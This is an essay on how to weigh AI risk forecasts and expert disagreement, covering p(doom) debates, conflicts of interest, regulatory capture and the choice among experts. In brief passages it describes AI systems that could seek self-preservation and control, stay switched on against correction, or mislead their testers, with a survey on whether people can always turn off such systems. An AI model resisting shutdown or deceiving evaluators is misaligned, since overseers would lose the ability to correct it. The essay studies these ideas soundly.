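Hickman, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that everyone makes claims about the future, and that numbers are clearer than words. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers will interpret differently. Hickman, who disclosed working for Metaculus, also defends forecasts of events with few precedents. In December 2021 Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their forecast rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before Russia invaded,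 while some commentators were still writing that no invasion would happen.

That is a good argument for forecasting wars, but it rests on one success, chosen afterwards, and countries have invaded their neighbours many times. Hickman argues more persuasively that changes in an estimate can be useful even when the estimate itself isn't. If the same people double their estimate after a cyberattack, a government learns that they consider the attack important.

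Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can in principle give a probability to a unique event, but they argue that P(doom) estimates lack the justification that a government owes to the people whose freedom it restricts. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) nevertheless accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that people can hold about any event, including a unique one. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* makes a point about evidence that is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would probably give a very low estimate of extinction risk, but that estimate would cover only today's technology.

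A weaker point in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which a reader noted in a comment, is their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, how do they know which way a policy would move it? They partly answer this in a footnote, saying that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. Most laws do work that way, but a company can't sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe, even if nobody can say how likely it is to be harmful.

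Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to most of the forecasts scored earlier. They think predictions about AI's test scores and economic effects can be useful, and that success with some is evidence of skill with others. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would reach "parity" with humans before 2040, but didn't think it meant much because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

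### Who gains

AI companies make money from the belief that AGI is near. The AI Now Institute argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", since a technology that will solve everything seems to justify any expense or harm. For example, it says that Eric Schmidt dismissed the climate harm from data centres on the grounds that people were unlikely to solve climate change without AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* adds that companies define AGI in ways that suit their finances.

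The institute exaggerates when it says that companies "constantly assert" that AGI is months or weeks away. It cites Altman's *Reflections* and a 2023 Microsoft paper, but neither gives such a date. Other forecasts in the institute's essay range from about two to ten years.

Warnings about AI may also help the companies that build it. Bender and Hanna think that stories about dangerous machines make the people who build them seem powerful, even godlike. The AI Now Institute says that the people most worried about extinction have done as much as anyone to speed the industry up. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes an essay by James O'Sullivan, a digital humanities lecturer, who finds it suspicious that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it.

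The coincidence has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects a technology to transform the world has more reason to work on it than someone who thinks it's a fad. Warnings are also an odd way to advertise. They may impress an investor or a general, but they give lawmakers a reason to regulate the product and customers a reason to avoid it.

Bender and Hanna's charge that p(doom) distracts people from present harms is easier to test. Their examples include Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software matched them to pictures of other people. Woodruff was eight months pregnant. But in 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. The experiments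 can't show how senators react, and Bender and Hanna's story is about a Senate forum in 2023, where Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone for their p(doom) and got answers from 0 to 90%.

Investors who already hold shares in AI companies gain when a forecast excites others, while those about to buy would prefer a lower price. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible, then started an investment fund based on his views about AI. The fund gives him a financial interest in other people believing his forecast, but it also suggests that he believes it himself.

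Campaign groups gain donations and attention when people think AI is dangerous. Forecasting organisations often depend on the same donors. Open Philanthropy, which has long worried about AI risk, has funded both Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. A donor who thought AI was a fad would probably fund something else. The institute has still published results that are awkward for people who worry about AI, such as the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk of extinction.

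Critics also stand to gain. Bender and Hanna have a book and a podcast to promote, and newsletters that call AI a bubble have a large audience. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, says Bender and Hanna rarely respond to objections and write as if their conclusions were obvious.

None of these interests shows that a forecast is wrong, but they can distort the work of sincere people. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable results more often than other studies did. Medicine deals with this by making researchers register their trials in advance and disclose their funding, so that readers don't have to guess at motives. Forecasters could do the same. Readers should be most suspicious of an interested party when nobody else can see the evidence, as with the forecasts that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

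### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means an industry gets the government to regulate in the industry's interest. In late November 2026, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, accused Amodei of seeking it, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei had just proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and government power to block the training or release of a model.

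Sacks says these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies that make small custom models can't. If the audits and assessments cost $20 million a year, Anthropic, which takes in $17 billion a quarter, would cover them with less than three hours of revenue. A start-up with $10 million in annual revenue would need twice that revenue to cover them.

The argument depends on whom the law covers. Amodei's proposals are for frontier labs, and a law could exempt everyone else. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and alter. So lawmakers would have to choose between burdening small companies and leaving some dangerous models unregulated.

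A rule can also benefit both the company that supports it and everyone else. In the 1980s, DuPont came to support international limits on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It was the biggest maker of those chemicals and was well placed to sell substitutes. The limits worked, and the ozone layer is recovering.

Sacks has interests of his own. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in hundreds of technology companies with ties to AI while advising the president. He denied having a conflict of interest. He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic". He prefers to leave safety to product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause.

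### Do they believe it?

The four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The next day, in September, Sacks proposed a way to find out whether the companies mean it, telling them to slow down and ask for nothing in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

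A company might sincerely want everyone to stop but refuse to slow down alone, just as people who think taxes are too low rarely send the government extra money. It might think that stopping by itself would only give the lead to a more reckless rival.

A company slowing down on its own would be better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic has done a little of this by delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. That does very little for safety, but it counts for somewhat more as evidence of sincerity because the company is in a close race. VandeHei and Allen also cite a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training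 new ones. If the warnings were only marketing, we would expect employees to be less worried than their bosses.

The best evidence about individuals is what they were willing to lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, and Altman said he was embarrassed that the documents had allowed it. Kokotajlo didn't lose the money, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. His refusal is strong evidence that he believed his criticisms of OpenAI, though not that his forecasts are right.

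Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, whose influence depends on people taking its forecasts seriously. In 2025 he pushed back his date for AGI, which invited ridicule from people who remembered the title *AI 2027*. Sarma and colleagues call revisions like this a healthy sign. Kokotajlo made the change more than two years before his original date arrived, explained why, and later moved the date closer again. That distinguishes him from the doomsday prophets a cynic might compare him to, who usually postpone the date after it has passed.

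Forecasters can also show that they mean it by betting. In 2017 Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of AI. Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. The pessimist gets the money in advance because he couldn't collect it after winning. But these are also the terms of a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation, and $200 is a small amount to risk for the sake of a reputation.

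Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, risked more in his bet with Gary Marcus about the ten tasks mentioned earlier. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI can't do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can. At those odds, Brundage's side makes financial sense only for someone who thinks the chance of success is above 91%. We can infer less from Marcus's side, which makes sense for anyone who puts the chance below 91%.

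None of this rules out bad faith by other people, particularly those who have never risked anything on their predictions. The clearest proof would be a private forecast that contradicted a public one. Investigators caught the tobacco companies this way, through internal documents in which executives and scientists acknowledged dangers the companies denied in public. An AI company would look just as bad if it told investors AGI was two years away and told regulators it was decades away. So far, Anthropic's warnings to investors resemble the ones it gives everyone else, and American law punishes companies that mislead investors.

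Lobbying can reveal bad faith too. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required the developers of such models to write safety plans and have outsiders audit them. The company said that Congress should make these rules, not individual states. That is a respectable position, shared by many people without a stake in AI. But when a company supports regulation in general and opposes each particular bill, it is hard to tell whether it ever wanted any. The companies' lobbying on a federal bill that would slow them down would be better evidence of their sincerity than their essays.

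## Who counts as an expert when the field is unsettled?

A sincere forecaster with nothing to gain can still be wrong, so readers also have to decide whose judgement to trust. People usually look for someone who has done the job before, such as a surgeon who has performed the same operation 500 times. Nobody has such a record with AGI, because nobody has built a system that everyone accepts as AGI, let alone kept one under control for years.

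Prizes don't settle who counts as an expert either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could endanger civilisation, while LeCun dismisses the idea. All three know how neural networks work, so their disagreement must come from something the prize doesn't measure.

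### Practice and feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how experts' intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein, another psychologist, studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they compared their evidence and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people should trust an expert's intuition only when the situation is regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those signs.

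Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them closely identified a set of signs they were using, some not yet in the medical literature. The nurses had seen many sick babies and soon learned whether they had been right.

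The political experts whom Philip Tetlock studied met neither condition. Kahneman and Klein don't blame the experts, because they think large historical events are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. They argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

An engineer at an AI company is like the nurse on some questions and like the political expert on others. The engineer may guess that a change to the training method will help and find out within days, but has never been able to predict the arrival of AGI and see the result. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

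Experts often can't tell where their skill ends. Confidence depends largely on how coherent a person's information is, so a detailed and consistent story can make someone very sure of a bad forecast. Feedback can also mislead people. In the early twentieth century, a doctor became known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue. He was giving them the disease, because he didn't wash his hands between patients. An AI company gets slightly similar feedback if its forecasts attract the money that makes them come true.

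These conditions apply to intuition, but forecasters can use a formula instead. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas beat human judges in 63 and did worse in only 8. Formulas do well when the signs are weak because they apply even weak signs consistently. That may be why a simple extrapolation kept up with the forecasters of 2022. But a formula needs many similar past cases and conditions that don't change much, and while forecasters have plenty of past test scores, they have no past cases of AGI.

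### Doing the work and talking about it

In 2002, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans proposed another way to sort experts. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. People with interactional expertise can't, but they know enough to follow the arguments and discuss them with those who can.

Collins had spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, he and one of the physicists answered the same questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

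Many people who write about AI risk, including philosophers and forecasters, have at best interactional expertise in machine learning. Collins's result suggests that outsiders who have put in the time can judge many of the arguments, even though engineers sometimes dismiss them for never having trained a model. But Collins had spent years talking to physicists, which isn't comparable to reading a few articles about AI.

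Engineers are outsiders too when they talk about other people's jobs. When Hinton predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, he had contributory expertise in neural networks and none in radiology. The people who know most about a job may have no credentials. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government stopped farmers there from selling their sheep. Officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted until 2012. Government scientists had relied on studies of a different kind of soil and ignored much of what the farmers knew about their land and how sheep grazed on it.

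### Fields without a shared framework

Collins and Evans's distinction works best when there is an established field to contribute to. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn described what happens when there isn't one. In a mature science, researchers share a "paradigm", an earlier achievement that shows them which problems are worth solving and what a good solution looks like. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each start from their own foundations. Kuhn wrote that in the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. He came to the idea of paradigms partly by spending a year among social scientists, who disagreed about what counted as a proper problem far more than the natural scientists he knew did.

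A doctorate in a mature science shows that someone has mastered methods the whole field accepts, but in a field without a paradigm it may mainly show which school of thought they were trained in.

Machine learning researchers broadly agree on how to show that one training method is better than another. They have no comparable agreement on how to show that a system is generally intelligent or would accept correction from people. So a distinguished career in machine learning is good evidence that someone is right about training methods, but much weaker evidence that they are right about AGI or extinction.

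That doesn't make every opinion equally good. The rival schools of the eighteenth century all had to accept that a Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge, could give a person a nasty shock. Similarly, any view of AI has to account for both the proofs models have produced and the simple jobs they still get wrong.

### What each group knows and lacks

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, made a similar point about forecasting in *AI Timelines*, writing that his claims concerned topics that "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them". To estimate when AI will transform the world, a forecaster has to compare computer models with brains, work out what training will cost, judge whether the economy could grow explosively, and check how past predictions turned out. Those tasks belong to neuroscience, engineering, economics and history,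 and no job or degree covers them all.

Karnofsky particularly objected to relying only on AI researchers. He compared this to asking solar power or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they have some of the relevant knowledge but forecasting isn't their work. Exxon's history makes the comparison stronger. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues checked the global warming projections that Exxon's own scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003, and found that most were accurate. Exxon was publicly casting doubt on climate science at the time. So people inside an industry may know the answer, but outsiders can't rely on them to share it.

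| Group | What they know best | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Builders of leading models | What unreleased systems can do and which methods work | Practice at long-range forecasting, and distance from their own product |
| Academic AI researchers | How the methods work and where published claims fall short | Access to the strongest systems and the computing power to train them |
| Cognitive scientists | What human abilities consist of and how to test them fairly | A theory complete enough to show what a machine needs |
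| Forecasters | Trends, probabilities and how often similar events happen | Detailed knowledge of AI, and a good record over decades |
| AI safety researchers | How AI systems could go wrong or mislead their testers | Past disasters to learn from, and colleagues who joined without being worried |
| Economists | How technologies spread and what limits growth | Any past case of a technology that could do research itself |

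The careers charity 80,000 Hours reviewed the forecasts of five such groups in 2025 and found that each had different weaknesses. Two of the groups were superforecasters. In 2022, one put the chance of AGI by 2048 at 25%. In 2023 the other, Samotsvety, which had studied AI much more closely, put the chance by 2030 at about 28%. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which probably explains some of the gap. The rest could be because people expect AGI sooner when they know more about AI, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to study AI.

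Answering a question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040 requires several of these groups. Builders can say what the next models will probably do, economists can say how quickly companies will adopt them, and safety researchers can say whether tests would catch a dangerous one. But somebody still has to combine their answers, and nobody has had much practice at that.

To deal with this, Karnofsky's organisation commissioned reports on separate parts of the question and asked outside specialists to review them. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critical review by volunteers, credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports. Such reviews are a good way to find mistakes in each part, but an economist who approves a report on growth hasn't approved an estimate of how much computing a brain does, or the conclusion Karnofsky drew from both.

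Karnofsky also argued that people shouldn't wait for a consensus before acting. In the first weeks of COVID-19, the best available information already pointed to something serious, but institutions responded slowly because it didn't fit what they were used to. That is a good reason to prepare for AI early, though not to believe a particular date. Karnofsky recommended searching hard for flaws in his argument.

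More people study the question full-time now than in 2021, at organisations such as METR and Epoch AI. Sarma and colleagues still think these researchers come from too few disciplines, and would add econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology.

### How the choice of experts changes the answer

Anyone who surveys "AI experts" first has to decide who they are, and the main surveys have done this very differently:

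- Grace and colleagues wrote in 2023 to people who had published the year before in any of six leading venues, five of them conferences. This rule ignores people's opinions about AGI. But it includes someone who wrote one paper on spotting tumours in scans, and leaves out engineers at AI companies who don't publish.
- In the AAAI survey, the 76% who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI were 76% of the people who chose to answer that question.
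- The Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts on catastrophic risks for its 2022 tournament, partly through organisations that work on those risks. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.
- For its newer panel, the institute chose computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists, so the overall result depends on how many of each it invited.

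An older survey shows how much the choice of experts can matter. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups by what year they saw an even chance of human-level AI. People who had attended AGI conferences gave a median date of 2040. The most-cited AI researchers gave 2050, though only 29 of the 100 replied. The median for all respondents was 2040, but 72 of the 170 came from the AGI conferences.

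Choosing experts by a neutral rule doesn't settle who has expertise. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, all the respondents had published at one of the same two conferences, but those from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those from North America in 74. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference to the forecasts, so they didn't show which respondents, if any, knew more about when AGI would arrive.

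#### Familiarity with AI safety

Some AI safety researchers think their critics simply haven't read the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew certain terms and what they thought about the risks. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on.

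Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but the results show that 21% knew it at least fairly well.) Those who knew the term better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, and the same was true of scalable oversight. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

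There is only weak evidence for Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried about AI also have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so the correlation doesn't show that sceptics would change their minds if they learned it.

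The sample makes this worse, because about one person in ten answered the emailed invitation, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship in which Field did the study. The group of safety researchers also seems to have been very small, since each average Field reports for it is a multiple of one-seventh, as it would be with seven respondents.

Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read a short passage chosen at random, either a warning about the dangers of technology or a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions barely changed in either group. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, we might expect a larger effect, though a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test.

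Experts can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data. Machine learning researchers do this all the time. And although most of the experts didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

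The survey is more useful as a description of two outlooks. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can switch off, and tend to want AGI sooner. Others expect it to act more like an agent with drives of its own, and want to go slower. Each outlook is a cluster of opinions, much like the rival schools Kuhn described. But 77% of the sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the groups have more in common than one would think from their public arguments.

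### Whether experts agree on good work

Experts who can't agree about the future might still agree about which research is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected evidence on this while building a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

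Before the discussions, two researchers who compared the same proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time, so the discussions didn't produce general agreement. Agreement was higher, at 68%, when Baig and colleagues counted only the judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion.

Agreement is higher on the finished test, which consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers' scores would match it 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

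Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and researchers make mistakes independently. If each researcher picks the better one with probability *p*, two of them agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 77% then means each is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% means about 62%. So the researchers may have had skill at telling very good proposals from poor ones, but only a little at ranking the rest.

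But they may also have agreed because they came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, where they could have learned the same tastes. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful results, and without that feedback the researchers can't learn whether their taste is any good. Their initial agreement may have been low partly because they had about six minutes for each proposal.

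Like AI safety researchers, machine learning researchers disagree about which results matter, even though they can measure whether a method works. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had two committees review the same 166 papers. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

### Evidence that only insiders see

Some people know more than others simply because an AI company has let them examine its systems. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants outside evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. It requires them to have expertise in testing advanced models and to own no shares in the company they evaluate.

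METR's study of Anthropic shows what such access can add. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Readers of only the public version could not have known how close to two the company's estimate was.

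The study also changed people's minds. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 50% about six weeks before the study came out. Many people had apparently discounted that estimate because it came from the company, whereas readers believed METR, which is partly why METR's access mattered.

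Readers had to trust METR without seeing most of its best evidence, because Anthropic had redacted it. METR was free to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. They also know that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together, so a reader who treats it as proof is more confident than the people who saw it.

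METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, Lorica notes. Even evaluators who own no shares in a company need its permission to come back, which might make them reluctant to embarrass it. It would help if several groups with different interests saw the same evidence and published separate conclusions. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's stronger proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read everything.

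Insiders' judgements aren't always reliable, either. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff about how they used its models, METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company had framed the questions.

### Choosing between two experts

In a 2001 paper, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson who can't follow the technical arguments can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested looking at five things: how well each expert answers the other, how many other experts agree with each, what qualifications each has, what each stands to gain, and how often each has been right before.

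Goldman warned that the number of people who hold a view can be misleading evidence for it. If a hundred people believe something only because their guru told them, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. He thought experts' track records might be a layperson's best evidence about whom to trust. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can look at the sky that day and see whether the astronomer was right. Laypeople can check short-term predictions about AI in the same way, but not yet predictions about AGI.

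Suppose one expert says that AI will automate AI research within two years, and another says this is decades away. A reader who can't judge the technical arguments could do the following:

1. Find out what they disagree about. Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. Both might expect the same progress in programming and disagree about whether it counts as automating research. If they disagree about whether companies should build such systems, technical knowledge gives neither the last word.
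2. Divide the claim into parts, and ask who gets quick feedback on each. An engineer is a good guide to whether last month's training run went well, and an economist to how long hospitals take to adopt new software.
3. Read the exchange, not just the two opinions, and see who deals with the other's best objection. "You have never trained a model" is not an answer, and neither is "you work for an AI company".
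4. Count separate lines of evidence instead of signatures. Ten forecasters who all start from METR's time-horizon chart provide little more evidence than one.
5. Look up what each of them predicted two or three years ago about similar questions, including the predictions they no longer mention.
6. If the evidence is secret, ask who else has seen it and whether they were free to disagree in public.

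If readers have no good reason to trust one expert over the other, they can average the two estimates, but the result depends mostly on the method they choose. Say one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and the other at 0.01%. The ordinary average is about 5%, which is half the first estimate and 500 times the second. The geometric mean, which averages the two on a scale where each step multiplies the risk by the same amount, is about 0.3%. It is more useful to ask each expert what they expect to see in the next year that the other doesn't, and to check when the year is over.
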